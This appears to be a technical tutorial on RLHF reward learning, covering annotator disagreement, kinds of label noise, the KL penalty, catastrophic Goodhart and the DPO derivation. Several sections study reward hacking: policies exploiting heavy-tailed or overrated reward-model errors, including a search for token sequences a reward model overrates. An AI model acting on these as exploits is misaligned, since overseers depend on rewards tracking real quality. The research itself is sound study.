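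In tests with 30 seeds on real comparisons of language-model answers, using annotator agreement let the learned reward match the ordinary fit's benchmark score with about 30% fewer pairs. But each pair had four annotations, so using fewer pairs does not necessarily mean less human work. Asking annotators whether a preference was clear or slight raised the score by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.414). In simulated control tasks with 5,000 comparisons and five runs each, most differences were also too small to rule out chance.

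Several votes on the same pair can also serve directly as a soft label. If three of four annotators prefer a, the label is 0.75. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a split vote can only mean a small reward gap, even if people disagree because they want different things. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, instead give each answer a mean reward m and a spread s, which measures how much its value varies. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution, the win probability is:

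P(a beats b) = Φ((m(a) − m(b))/√(s(a)² + s(b)²))

Comparisons alone can't determine both the means and the spreads, because doubling them all leaves every win probability the same, just as doubling the rewards and τ does. Fang and colleagues solve this with anchors, which are two labels per answer that record whether its value exceeds a low threshold and a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. An answer that exceeds 0 on 84% of occasions and 1 on 50% has a mean of 1 and a spread of 1. If it exceeds 0 on only 69% of occasions but still exceeds 1 on 50%, the mean is still 1 but the spread is 2. Fang and colleagues prove that the errors in both the mean and the spread shrink as the data grow, at a rate limited by the smaller of the two sets of labels. In their simulations, the model recovered both quantities with anchors but not without them.

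They then trained reward models on four datasets in which annotators disagreed. On one of these, MultiPref, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 71.7% on the benchmark RewardBench with an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit to the vote shares. Adding a spread without anchors raised the score to 73.2%, and adding anchors raised it to between 78.4% and 82.1%. But on a second benchmark, PPE-P, two of the anchored versions scored 56.3% and 58.2%, lower than the ordinary fit's 59.3%.

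It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from separating the mean from the spread. The anchor labels came from an existing reward model or from a large language model acting as a judge, so they added outside information about answer quality. The proof assumes that anchor labels reflect the same varying human values as the comparisons, but automatic scores may not.

Fang and colleagues also used the spread in best-of-N selection on 500 prompts. They scored each answer by a low quantile of its estimated reward, which penalises a large spread, and this led to answers with a higher gold reward. The method resembles pessimism, which penalises uncertainty about rarely compared options. That uncertainty shrinks as comparisons accumulate, but a spread caused by real disagreement between people does not.

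## How label noise changes the learned reward

In the examples so far, most wrong labels came from the randomness in the Bradley–Terry model, and a learner can use that randomness to estimate how far apart two options are. Labels can also be wrong for other reasons, and researchers often call all of these errors noise. Collecting more labels reduces the effect of some errors, but with others it only makes the learner more confident in the wrong reward.

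### Four kinds of error

Bradley–Terry errors occur mostly on close pairs. More labels average them out, leaving the correct order and the correct gaps.

Uniform label noise flips each preference with the same probability ε, regardless of the reward gap between the two options. With enough labels, the better option still wins most of the recorded comparisons, but the reward gaps look smaller than they are.

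Some label flips mostly affect close pairs, for example when annotators guess because they can't see a difference. The better option still wins more often as long as fewer than half of the labels for each pair are reversed, but small gaps in the learned reward are too small compared with large ones.

With systematic bias, the labels follow a different reward from the hidden one. Suppose C is a long answer, and an annotator who likes length treats C's reward as 1.5 instead of 0. C then beats B 62% of the time, although B is better. The probability that the majority favours C is 80% after 11 labels and 99% after 101.

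| Kind of error | Which labels go wrong | What unlimited labels recover |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry randomness | Mostly those for close pairs, at a rate set by the margin | The order and the gaps |
| Uniform flips | The same extra share for every pair | Usually the order, with gaps that are too small |
| Flips on close pairs | An extra share for small margins only | Usually the order, with small gaps shrunk the most |
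| Systematic bias | Those where the annotator's reward disagrees with the hidden one | The annotator's reward |

The same overall error rate can come from random or consistent errors. If 20% of labels are wrong, each label may have had a 20% chance of being reversed, or annotators may always mislabel the same fifth of the pairs. Collecting more labels helps only in the first case.

### How uniform flips shrink the gaps

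If an option wins with probability p before any flips, its recorded win rate combines the wins that are kept, (1 − ε)p, with the losses that are flipped, ε(1 − p):

(1 − 2ε)p + ε = ½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

Flips therefore move every win rate towards one-half by the same proportion. As long as ε is below 0.5, the win rates keep their order, and the better option in each pair still wins more than half the time. At ε = 0.5, each label is equally likely to favour either option.

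Recorded win rates can't go above 1 − ε, even for an option that would otherwise always win. A learner that knows nothing about the flips converts win rates to gaps with the usual log-odds formula, so the largest gap it can infer for a pair is:

log((1 − ε)/ε)

With τ = 1, the inferred gaps are:

| Hidden gap | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
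| 2 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.32 | 0.39 |
| 9 | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.41 |
| Upper limit | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.41 |

Label noise multiplies very small reward gaps by about 1 − 2ε, shrinking them as a higher τ would. It shrinks large gaps by a much greater proportion. If A, B and C have rewards of 10, 1 and 0, the gap between A and B is nine times the gap between B and C. In the reward learned with ε = 0.2, it is only 2.4 times as large.

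The shrunken gaps are also inconsistent with each other. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and ε = 0.2, A beats B in 63.9% of the recorded comparisons, B beats C in 63.9% and A beats C in 72.8%. These rates imply gaps of 0.57, 0.57 and 0.99, but the third gap should equal the sum of the first two, which is 1.14. No set of three rewards produces all three win rates, so the flipped data no longer fit the Bradley–Terry model.

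A Bradley–Terry fit has to compromise. If the data contain each pair equally often, the fit matches each answer's predicted number of wins to its recorded number. By symmetry, the three learned rewards are equally spaced, and the spacing d satisfies:

σ(d) + σ(2d) = 0.639 + 0.728

The solution is d = 0.52, about half the true spacing of 1. A policy trained on this reward with β = 0.5 behaves like one trained on the hidden reward with a β of about 0.96, so it stays closer to the reference policy than the experimenter intended.

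A researcher could notice the flips from the contradiction between the gaps, but it is hard to detect. The A–C gap is 0.15 smaller than the sum of the other two, and that difference reaches two standard errors only after about 2,400 comparisons of each pair.

Flips on close pairs have the opposite effect. Suppose annotators reverse 30% of labels when the reward gap is 1 and none when it is 2. The inferred gaps are then 0.37 for A–B and B–C and 2 for A–C, so the A–C gap is much larger than the sum of the other two. Correcting for uniform flips would not fix this distortion.

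### The cost in extra labels

Suppose a beats b with a probability of ½ + δ, where δ is small. Flips reduce this to ½ + (1 − 2ε)δ. The recorded share of wins after M comparisons has a standard deviation of about 1/(2√M) with or without flips, because both probabilities are close to one-half. To identify the better option equally reliably, the learner therefore needs more labels by a factor of:

1/(1 − 2ε)²

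Randomly flipped labels multiply the number of labels needed to identify the better option with the same confidence by about 1.6 at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 at 20% and 25 at 40%. If the better option wins 55% of the time without flips, the learner needs about 270 labels for a 95% chance that the majority favours it. With 20% flips it needs about 750, and with 40% about 6,800.

Measuring the size of a large gap takes even more labels. When the hidden gap is 4, the worse option wins only 1.8% of the time, and the learner estimates the gap from how often that happens. With 20% of labels flipped, the worse option wins 21% of the recorded comparisons, mostly because of the flips. Even a learner that knows the flip rate then needs about 26 times as many labels to measure the gap as accurately as it could without flips.

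Each flipped label on an obvious pair also has a large effect on the fit. If the learned reward gap is 6, a gradient step on a wrong label changes the gap about 400 times as much as a step on a correct one. Bradley–Terry randomness produces such a label about once in 400 comparisons, but when 10% of labels are flipped, it appears about once in ten.

### When the order doesn't survive

The learned order can still be wrong when the data are sparse. Suppose ten poor options each have a reward 4 points below A's, and each appears in one comparison with A. Without flips, the chance that at least one beats A is 17%. With 20% flips, it rises to 91%. Bradley–Terry randomness rarely makes a very bad option win, but uniform flips often do. A policy that maximises the learned reward may then choose the bad option.

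Even with unlimited labels, the order can be wrong if some pairs appear much more often than others. Suppose P, Q, R and S have rewards of 6, 4, 2 and 0, and the data compare only P with S, Q with R, and R with S. Without flips, the fit correctly puts P 6 points above S and Q 4 points above S. With ε = 0.2, P is only 1.38 above S, close to the upper limit for one comparison. Q is 0.99 above R and R is 0.99 above S, so Q is 1.97 above S and ranks ahead of P.

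The fit underrates P because P's whole advantage appears in one pair, where flipped labels hide most of it. More labels for the same three pairs wouldn't help, but comparing P with Q as often as the other pairs would restore the order. With unlimited labels and every pair compared equally often, this reversal can't happen, because a Bradley–Terry fit then ranks options by their total wins, and uniform flips don't change the order of those totals.

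The same mistake can occur in a linear testbed. Suppose one feature has a true weight of 6 and another a weight of 4, and each pair of options differs either by a full unit of the first feature or by half a unit of the second. The hidden reward gaps are then 6 and 2. With 20% of the labels flipped, the learned weights are 1.38 and 1.97, so the less important feature gets the larger weight.

A reward model that is too simple can rank answers wrongly even when no labels are flipped. For example, suppose a medium-length answer has a reward of 2, a long one 1 and a short one 0, but the model computes reward as length times a single weight. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the fitted weight is positive, so the long answer ranks first. The medium answer's wins over the long one then look like annotator errors under the model, and collecting more comparisons in the same proportions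 doesn't change the ranking.

### Simulated annotators and random errors

Lee and colleagues tested several kinds of error separately in their 2021 benchmark for control tasks. Their simulated annotator compares two short segments of behaviour by total hidden reward. It discards the pair if both totals are below a threshold. If not, it records a tie when the totals are close enough. Otherwise, it draws a winner from the Bradley–Terry model and reverses the label with probability ε.

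The experiments use six annotators, created by changing one setting at a time. One makes no mistakes, one follows the Bradley–Terry model with τ = 1, one reverses 10% of otherwise correct labels, one discards poor pairs, one records ties, and one gives more weight to the end of a segment. The last annotator counts a reward ten steps before the end at 35% of its true value. This bias is systematic because the annotator consistently judges segments by the wrong total.

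The experiments trained agents on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs per setting. They compared an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method with PEBBLE, which explores varied behaviour before requesting labels and relabels its past experience with each newly learned reward. Both methods did fairly well with error-free labels, ties or discarded pairs, but often poorly when labels were flipped 10% of the time or drawn from a Bradley–Terry model. Neither method received information about the type of annotator.

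On the harder walking task, ties and discarded pairs led to better results than error-free labels. Ties may help because they indicate that the gap between two options is small, which the learner can't infer from an error-free choice of winner.

The benchmark doesn't show whether flips are worse than Bradley–Terry errors. With τ fixed at 1, the share of wrong Bradley–Terry labels depends on the size of a task's rewards, so it may be far from the 10% flip rate. The agents also chose their own behaviour and learned from changing rewards, so an early labelling error could affect which segments the annotator saw later. The results show that random errors can harm training as a whole, but not how much of that harm comes from the reward fit.

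Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, studied a simpler problem in which they could control the flip rate. Each prompt is a point in a high-dimensional space and belongs to one of two groups. Of the two possible answers, one is better for the first group and the other for the second. A parameter γ describes how tightly each group clusters around its centre. The model is trained on prompts, some with wrong labels, and has to learn which answer is better for new prompts.

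They prove that the error on new prompts can stay very small at any flip rate below a limit that approaches 50% as the number of samples grows. Tolerating a flip rate of ε requires a number of samples that grows at least in proportion to 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), ignoring logarithmic factors. The dependence on ε is the same as for a single near-tied pair. Nearly the same guarantee holds for Bradley–Terry labels if the temperature is converted into an equivalent flip rate.

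The theorem is more useful for estimating how the required amount of data grows than for estimating how much data a real experiment needs. It requires the groups to be far apart, but it also sets an upper limit on their separation that depends on the number of samples. With the paper's constants, both conditions can hold only when there are more than 26 billion samples.

Im and Li generated points in 512 dimensions and trained a linear model for ten passes through the data, averaging the results for each setting over 100 runs. They varied γ from 1/8 to 2, the number of samples from 200 to 2,000, and the flip rate from 0 to 50% in steps of 2.5 percentage points. They also compared three training losses, including the one used in DPO.

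For all three losses, accuracy stayed close to its noise-free level at moderate flip rates when the groups were tightly clustered. It began to fall at lower flip rates when the groups were more spread out, and at higher flip rates when the samples were larger. Near a flip rate of 50%, accuracy fell roughly linearly towards chance. Im and Li saw similar trends when they fine-tuned language models on data with added errors.

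These results agree with the calculation that flips preserve the order if there are enough labels. They don't test whether the learned gaps are the right size, because accuracy depends only on the order.

### A biased source of labels

Experimenters often have a few human labels and many cheap labels from another model, whose labels may be systematically biased. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to combine the two. The hidden reward is a weighted sum of 20 features, and the learner gets 50 pairs with human-style labels and 5,000 with labels from a simulated teacher.

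The human-style labels include a normally distributed error in the reward gap, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The paper calls roughly 30% of the pairs ambiguous, but the error reverses only about 2.5% of the labels because typical gaps are much larger than the error. The teacher makes no random errors, but its weights differ from the true ones by a fixed vector of length μ. At μ = 1, it mislabels roughly 7% of pairs, mostly those with small reward gaps. A researcher who knew only the teacher's error rate and which pairs it mislabeled could mistake this bias for random errors on close pairs.

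The analysis compares the average gradient from a batch of labels with the gradient that unlimited correct human labels would give. With n human labels, the expected squared error is:

σ_h²/n

With N teacher labels, it is:

B² + σ_f²/N

Here σ_h² and σ_f² are the variances of the gradient from a single human label and a single teacher label, and B is the size of the teacher's bias. More teacher labels shrink the second term but leave B² unchanged. The teacher is still the better source if its bias is small compared with the random error from having few human labels.

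ABC-Align mixes the two sources. It also gets the teacher's labels for the pairs that humans labelled, and uses the disagreements to estimate the bias. It then removes a share a of the bias. Removing all of it (a = 1) makes the gradient correct on average but adds the random error of the small human sample. With many teacher labels, the best share is:

a = B²/(B² + S/n)

S is the part of the variance in the human-label gradients that the teacher's labels can't explain. Methods that remove all the bias can't get a squared error below S/n, however many teacher labels they have. If B² equals S/n, removing half of the bias is best, and it also halves the squared error. These quantities aren't known in advance, so ABC-Align adjusts the mixture during training.

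Frankel and colleagues varied μ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2 and averaged the results over 25 trials. They measured how many of 10,000 new pairs the learned reward ordered correctly. Up to μ = 0.4, ABC-Align nearly matched training on teacher labels alone, and it did better than training on human labels alone or removing all the bias. Its advantage came mainly from pairs with small gaps. As μ increased, ABC-Align relied more on the human labels, and its accuracy fell gradually.

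The experiment doesn't include a really bad teacher. Even its most biased teacher (μ = 1) was probably a better source than the human labels alone. A simple learner could set its weights by averaging the feature differences between recorded winners and losers. It would misorder about a fifth of new pairs if it used 50 human-style labels, compared with about 7% if it used that teacher's labels.

Flipping a teacher's labels at random with probability ε changes an average label of p by ε(2p − 1). This is zero only for exact ties, so the fitted reward gaps are too small however many labels the teacher provides. In later tests on language models, Frankel and colleagues call such a teacher unbiased because the flips affect both answers equally, which is reasonable if only the order of the answers matters.

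Still, random flips do less lasting damage to the learned order in this testbed than the teacher's bias does. If the 5,000 labels followed the hidden reward except for 20% reversed at random, the same simple learner would misorder about 4% of new pairs. With 500,000 such labels, it would misorder only about 0.4%. The teacher at μ = 1 gives far fewer wrong labels, but with 500,000 labels from this teacher, the learner would still misorder about 7% of new pairs.

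## What the KL penalty does to a policy trained on an imperfect reward

Once the learner has fitted a reward, the penalised objective J(π) = E[r̂(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) normally has a single best policy, and a short calculation finds it. For one prompt, define:

π̂(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r̂(y)/β)/Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r̂(y)/β)

Taking logarithms gives r̂(y) = β log(π̂(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. If we put this into the objective for any policy π, the terms containing π_ref cancel and leave:

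J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π̂)

Only the second term depends on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π̂, so the best policy is π̂.

The factor π_ref(y) is an answer's starting weight. An answer that the reference policy never gives stays at zero, however high its learned reward. The factor exp(r̂(y)/β) scales that weight, so raising an answer's learned reward by β multiplies its weight by e (about 2.7). Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A very large β leaves the policy close to the reference, and a β near zero puts almost all the probability on the answer with the highest learned reward. DPO uses the same formula, rearranged to express the reward in terms of the policy.

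In the three-answer example, where A, B and C have hidden rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the reference policy is uniform and β = 1, the weights are in the ratio 7.39 : 2.72 : 1. If the learned reward is correct, the best policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and its average hidden reward is 1.58. The best policy also depends on the reference policy. If the reference policy gave A only 1% of the time and split the rest equally between B and C, the best policy would give A 3.9% of the time and B 70%.

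For a language model, Z is a sum over every possible text, so nobody can compute it. Training moves the policy towards π̂ in small steps and may stop well short of it.

### Flipped labels and the strength of the penalty

With a flip rate of 0.2 and unlimited labels, the learned rewards for A, B and C are about 1.04, 0.52 and 0. At β = 1, the best policy for these rewards chooses A, B and C with probabilities 0.514, 0.305 and 0.181. Its average hidden reward is 1.33, compared with 1.58 without label flips, because it stays closer to the reference policy. Its divergence from the reference is 0.085 nats instead of 0.27.

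The best policy depends only on the ratio r̂/β, so the flips have the same effect here as a stronger penalty, and lowering β to 0.52 restores the clean policy exactly.

The effect of a given β therefore depends on the noise level. If the hidden reward falls when the flip rate rises at a fixed β, the cause may be less informative labels or a penalty that has become stronger relative to the learned reward. Tuning β separately at each flip rate, or comparing policies at the same KL divergence, helps separate the two effects.

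The repair is exact only because the learned rewards are a scaled-down copy of the hidden ones. If the hidden rewards for A, B and C are instead 10, 1 and 0, and the data compare only A with B and B with C, 20% flips shrink the learned gaps from 9 and 1 to 1.39 and 0.57. No single β then restores the right odds for both pairs, because A and B need a β of 0.15 while B and C need 0.57.

With finite data, the repair fails even for evenly spaced rewards, because lowering β magnifies random errors along with the real gaps. With 100 comparisons of each pair in the original example and 20% flips, the learned gap between A and B has a standard error of about 0.17. Dividing by 0.52 raises this to 0.33 in the policy's log-odds, compared with 0.19 for clean labels at β = 1. With only 20 comparisons of each pair, the noisy fit ranks B above A about 7% of the time, compared with well under 1% for clean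 labels. When it does, a weaker penalty pushes the policy further towards the wrong answer. The experimenter also needs to know the flip rate to choose the right β.

### How the penalty reduces the number of labels needed

Besides limiting how far a policy can move, the penalty makes the best policy easier to learn. Let π* be the best penalised policy for the hidden reward. By the same calculation as before, the shortfall of a learned policy π on the penalised objective, scored with the hidden reward, is exactly:

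J(π*) − J(π) = β KL(π ‖ π*)

For small errors in the learned reward, this divergence is proportional to the square of the error. The errors shrink as 1/√n, where n is the number of labels, so the shortfall can shrink as 1/n. Without a penalty, a tiny error can make the policy switch completely from one nearly tied option to another, and in the worst case the shortfall shrinks only as 1/√n.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, turned this into a bound on the number of labels. In a bandit problem, each choice earns a reward at once, with no later steps, as when a model picks one answer to a prompt. The number of labels their method needs to get within α of the best penalised objective grows as 1/(βα) once α is small enough, whereas earlier analyses gave 1/α², the same as without a penalty. Making α ten times smaller then takes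 about ten times as many labels instead of a hundred times. They also prove that some problems require at least the smaller of 1/(βα) and 1/α² labels, up to constants and a factor for the complexity of the reward functions. The saving appears only when α is smaller than about β.

The method collects labels in two stages. It first collects comparisons of answers from the reference policy, fits a reward to them and computes the best policy for that reward. It then collects comparisons using that policy and refits the reward to all the data. The number of labels needed in the first stage grows as D²/β², where D measures how badly the reference policy covers the options. D is large if two candidate reward functions can nearly agree on the reference policy's usual answers but disagree strongly on others. Coverage affects only the first stage, so it doesn't multiply the number of labels needed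 for greater accuracy.

The proof also assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the true reward is among the functions the learner can fit, and that the learner can find both the best-fitting reward and the best penalised policy for it. Rewards must lie between 0 and a known limit B, and the bound on the number of labels grows as e^B, which is about 7.4 when B is 2 and about 22,000 when B is 10.

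The guarantee applies to the penalised objective, and a policy can do well on that while earning much less hidden reward than it could. In the example with β = 1, the policy trained on flipped labels falls only 0.06 short on the penalised objective but earns 0.24 less hidden reward than the clean policy. Even the clean policy earns 0.42 less than always answering A. A strong penalty makes the problem easier partly because it leaves so little to learn. With β = 10, the best penalised policy earns 1.07, barely more than the reference policy's 1.

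Suppose the aim is instead to get within α of the highest possible hidden reward. With a uniform reference over three answers, the penalty can reduce hidden reward by at most β log 3, or about 1.10β. To guarantee a loss no greater than α, the experimenter would set β to at most about α/1.10. With β proportional to α, 1/(βα) scales as 1/α² again, so the faster rate no longer applies.

Later work relaxes the coverage condition for learners that collect labels as they go. It usually measures regret, the total shortfall on the penalised objective over T rounds. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) removes the extra coverage assumption by making the learner optimistic, so that it tries options whose rewards are still uncertain. According to *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025), regret can still grow only as log T without this deliberate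 exploration, if the learner follows the best policy for its current reward estimate. The penalty limits how much that policy can change any answer's probability relative to the reference policy, so the learner keeps sampling a variety of answers.

Greedy sampling works well only when the KL penalty is strong enough. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, prove a regret bound for greedy sampling that no longer depends on how hard the reward functions are to explore. However, for rewards between 0 and 1, the bound contains the factor e^(2/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. This factor is 7.4 at β = 1 and about 485 million at β = 0.1. They also ran a small simulation with three contexts, three actions and five candidate reward functions, in which the learner saw rewards directly. Over 5,000 rounds and ten random seeds, greedy sampling had much lower regret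 than an optimistic method under strong and moderate penalties. Under very weak penalties, greedy sampling could get stuck on poor actions, and the optimistic method did better.

For a fixed dataset of noisy reward scores, Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, locate the boundary between the two rates. They study a table of S prompts and A options, with C as the largest factor by which the best policy raises any option's probability. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the worst-case shortfall of their method is:

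- SAC/(βn) when β is above about √(SAC/n)
- √(SAC/n) when β is below it

Matching lower bounds show that no method can do much better in the worst case. In the three-answer example, SAC is at most 9, and the boundary for 10,000 samples is at a β of about 0.03. A would be enormous in a table of all possible texts, so a language model can benefit from the faster rate only if its reward function generalises between answers.

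*Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (Wu, Thareja and colleagues, 2025) adds random label flips to the penalised problem. The flips are deliberate, to hide annotators' real preferences, so the fit can account for the known flip rate ε. The shortfall still shrinks as 1/n, but n flipped labels are only as informative as (1 − 2ε)²n clean ones, the same reduction as for a single nearly tied pair.

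### When the error is independent of the hidden reward

All of these guarantees assume that the learner can represent the hidden reward, so that more labels eventually remove the error. A trained reward model may have errors that more labels of the same kind don't remove. The simplest way to describe them is as a learned reward equal to the hidden reward plus an independent error u:

r̂(y) = r(y) + u(y)

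If r and u are both normally distributed over the reference policy's answers, the average hidden reward of answers with a given learned reward follows a regression formula, which Gao and colleagues use as a model of selection:

E[r | r̂] = E[r] + (r̂ − E[r̂]) × Var(r)/(Var(r) + Var(u))

Suppose r and u both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Answers with a learned reward of 3 then have an average hidden reward of 1.5. In best-of-16, the chosen answer has an average learned reward of about 2.50 and an average hidden reward of about 1.25. Without the error, the average hidden reward would be 1.77. On average, the hidden reward keeps rising by half as much as the learned reward, however strong the selection.

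This kind of error interacts with β differently from flipped labels. The weight exp(r̂/β) is the product of exp(r/β) and exp(u/β). Since r and u are independent, selecting for u doesn't change the distribution of r. At a given β, the policy therefore earns the same hidden reward as it would without the error, but it moves further from the reference policy. In the example with both variances equal to 1 and β = 1, the hidden reward rises by 1 with or without the error, but the error raises the divergence from 0.5 to 1 nat. Raising β to 1.41 brings the divergence back to 0.5 nats but reduces the gain in hidden reward to 0.71.

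Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give a more general version for errors that need not be normal. If the hidden reward and the error are independent, neither has a heavy tail, and the hidden reward has no upper limit, then the best policy's average hidden reward grows without limit as β approaches zero. (For an error with an exponential tail, the best policy exists only while β stays above a certain value, so it is safer to apply the result to thinner tails, such as the normal one.)

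### Heavy-tailed error

The result changes if extreme errors are common enough. A policy that chooses only from a set of answers with total probability q under the reference policy, and keeps their relative proportions, has a divergence of log(1/q). If the error is standard normal, choosing only answers overrated by at least 100 gives a divergence of about 5,000 nats. If the probability of an error above x falls as 1/x³, the divergence is only 13.8 nats. With β = 1, the penalty is then much smaller than the gain of 100 in learned reward.

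Kwa and colleagues show that the policy doesn't even have to pay this cost in full. Their argument begins, like the previous one, with a learned reward equal to the hidden reward plus an error. It then assumes that the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Choose a high threshold t and raise the probability of answers whose error exceeds it to 10/t, leaving the proportions otherwise unchanged. These answers add at least t each, so the average error rises by about 10 or more. If q(t) is their original total probability, the divergence is approximately:

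(10/t) log((10/t)/q(t))

Rarer answers have a larger logarithm, but the policy also has to choose them less often. The shape of the tail determines which effect is stronger:

| Threshold t | Divergence with a 1/t³ tail | With an exponential tail | With a normal tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.06 nats | 9.7 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 10.0 | 50,000 |

With the heavy tail, the divergence falls towards zero while the gain stays at 10 or more, and the same construction works for any larger gain. Some policies therefore score arbitrarily high on the penalised objective, however large β is. Z is then infinite, and the formula for the best policy no longer gives an answer.

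The final premise is that the hidden reward itself does not have a heavy tail. A policy with a divergence near zero then has almost the same average hidden reward as the reference policy. So some policies have an enormous learned reward and a tiny divergence but almost no improvement in hidden reward. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Unlike the result for light tails, this argument does not require the error and the hidden reward to be independent.

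It proves that such policies exist but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed β, the learned reward and the divergence will more probably grow together, and the hidden reward may then rise too. They are more worried about training that adjusts β to hold the divergence at a target, as some RLHF systems do. A policy can then raise its learned reward by making rare exploits more extreme, while giving up some quality in its ordinary answers to keep the divergence on target. They consider this plausible but do not prove it.

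The same problem arises without a KL penalty when an agent simply accepts any answer whose learned reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is heavy-tailed and independent of the hidden reward, and the hidden reward has a sufficiently lighter tail, the accepted answers become no better than average as the threshold rises. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from the same additive model. It finds only a very weak effect for normal errors, but when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the hidden reward, the learned and hidden rewards are negatively correlated among the top-scoring options.

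A bounded reward function rules out the heavy-tailed case. But clipping rewards can introduce errors if the hidden reward has extreme values. For example, a trading agent with clipped profits could get the same reward for a ruinous loss as for a large one.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models give heavy-tailed scores, using one model with 1.4 billion parameters and another, Starling, with 7 billion. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 short texts written by a chat model. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores for the chat model's texts. Starling's scores for random tokens had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but the evidence was ambiguous.

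Random samples rarely contain the most extreme cases, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling overrates. The best one they found was far too improbable to be a useful exploit. A policy that used it 1% of the time would move 13.35 nats from the chat model and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. These results are reassuring about the two models, but the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts. The measurements also concern the learned reward as a whole, so a light tail suggests, but does not prove, that the error has a light tail too.

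### When the best-scoring answers are bad ones

If a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of the hidden reward, the hidden reward should keep rising as the policy optimises the learned one. In Gao and colleagues' language-model experiments, it eventually fell, so at least one of these assumptions must be wrong there. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent. For instance, a reward model that has learned to reward length may give its highest scores to answers that are much too long, so that its errors are largest where quality is poor.

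To see how much this matters, we can add a fourth answer, D, to the running example. D has a hidden reward of 0 but a learned reward of 10, and the reference policy gives it once in a million times. The other answers keep their correct rewards and share the remaining probability equally.

| β | Probability of D | Average learned reward | Average hidden reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | below 0.001% | 1.07 | 1.07 |
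| 1 | 0.6% | 1.63 | 1.57 |
| 0.5 | 96% | 9.66 | 0.08 |

Every reward here is bounded, and the penalty works well at β = 1. Halving β makes the policy usually choose D and eliminates the gain. If we replace D with one copy each of A, B and C, all equally rare and equally overrated, and each with the same hidden reward as its original, the error is independent of the hidden reward. The copies' learned rewards are 12, 11 and 10, so at β = 0.5 the policy chooses them more than 99% of the time, but its average hidden reward is 1.85.

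Stronger selection on the learned reward can stop improving the answers even when the errors average zero at every level of hidden reward. Kwa and colleagues describe a normally distributed hidden reward with a standard deviation of 1, and an error with a standard deviation of 2 that affects only answers whose hidden reward is between −1 and 1. Answers with a very high learned reward are then nearly always mediocre ones with a large positive error, because answers good enough to score that high without error are even rarer. Kwa and colleagues state that the average hidden reward of the selected answers tends to 0 as the selection threshold rises. The limit is actually 1, because the better mediocre answers need a smaller error to pass the threshold, but their point stands because the average still levels off.

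*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) develops a version of the theory without the independence assumption. In practice, the penalty protects the policy only if it stops it before it reaches answers like D, and Gao and colleagues found that the penalty's effect on the gold reward was similar to ending training early. The right value of β therefore depends on where the reward model's worst errors are. An experimenter with a hidden reward can check this, but a developer with only human labels usually can't.

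## Fitting a reward first or training the policy directly

Fitting a reward and then training a policy on it takes two stages. DPO merges them by inverting the formula for the best penalised policy, which expresses the reward in terms of the policy.

### Deriving the DPO loss

For a reward r, the best penalised policy is π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z. Solving for the reward gives:

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

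Any policy that gives every answer some probability is therefore the best penalised policy for some reward, known as its implicit reward. The term β log Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one answer's reward from another's:

r(a) − r(b) = β log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) − β log(π(b)/π_ref(b))

DPO therefore never has to compute Z. Putting the margin into the Bradley–Terry model with τ = 1, and taking the average negative log-probability of the labels, gives the DPO loss:

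L(π) = −(1/n) Σ log σ(β log(π(winner)/π_ref(winner)) − β log(π(loser)/π_ref(loser)))

This is the usual loss for fitting a reward, with the policy's implicit reward in place of r̂. In the three-answer example with a uniform reference policy, β = 1 and unlimited labels, the loss is smallest when log(π(A)/π(B)) equals the true margin of 1. The other pairs determine the remaining ratios, and the resulting policy is the same one that two-stage training finds.

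DPO needs only one supervised training run on a fixed dataset, whereas two-stage training usually has to generate new answers throughout its second stage. Two-stage training also has more settings to tune, as Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) point out in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*.

### When the two routes agree

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which both routes find the best penalised policy. The labels must be unlimited and follow the Bradley–Terry model, and training must find the exact optimum. The reward model must be able to represent the hidden reward, and the policy model must be able to represent the best policy for it.

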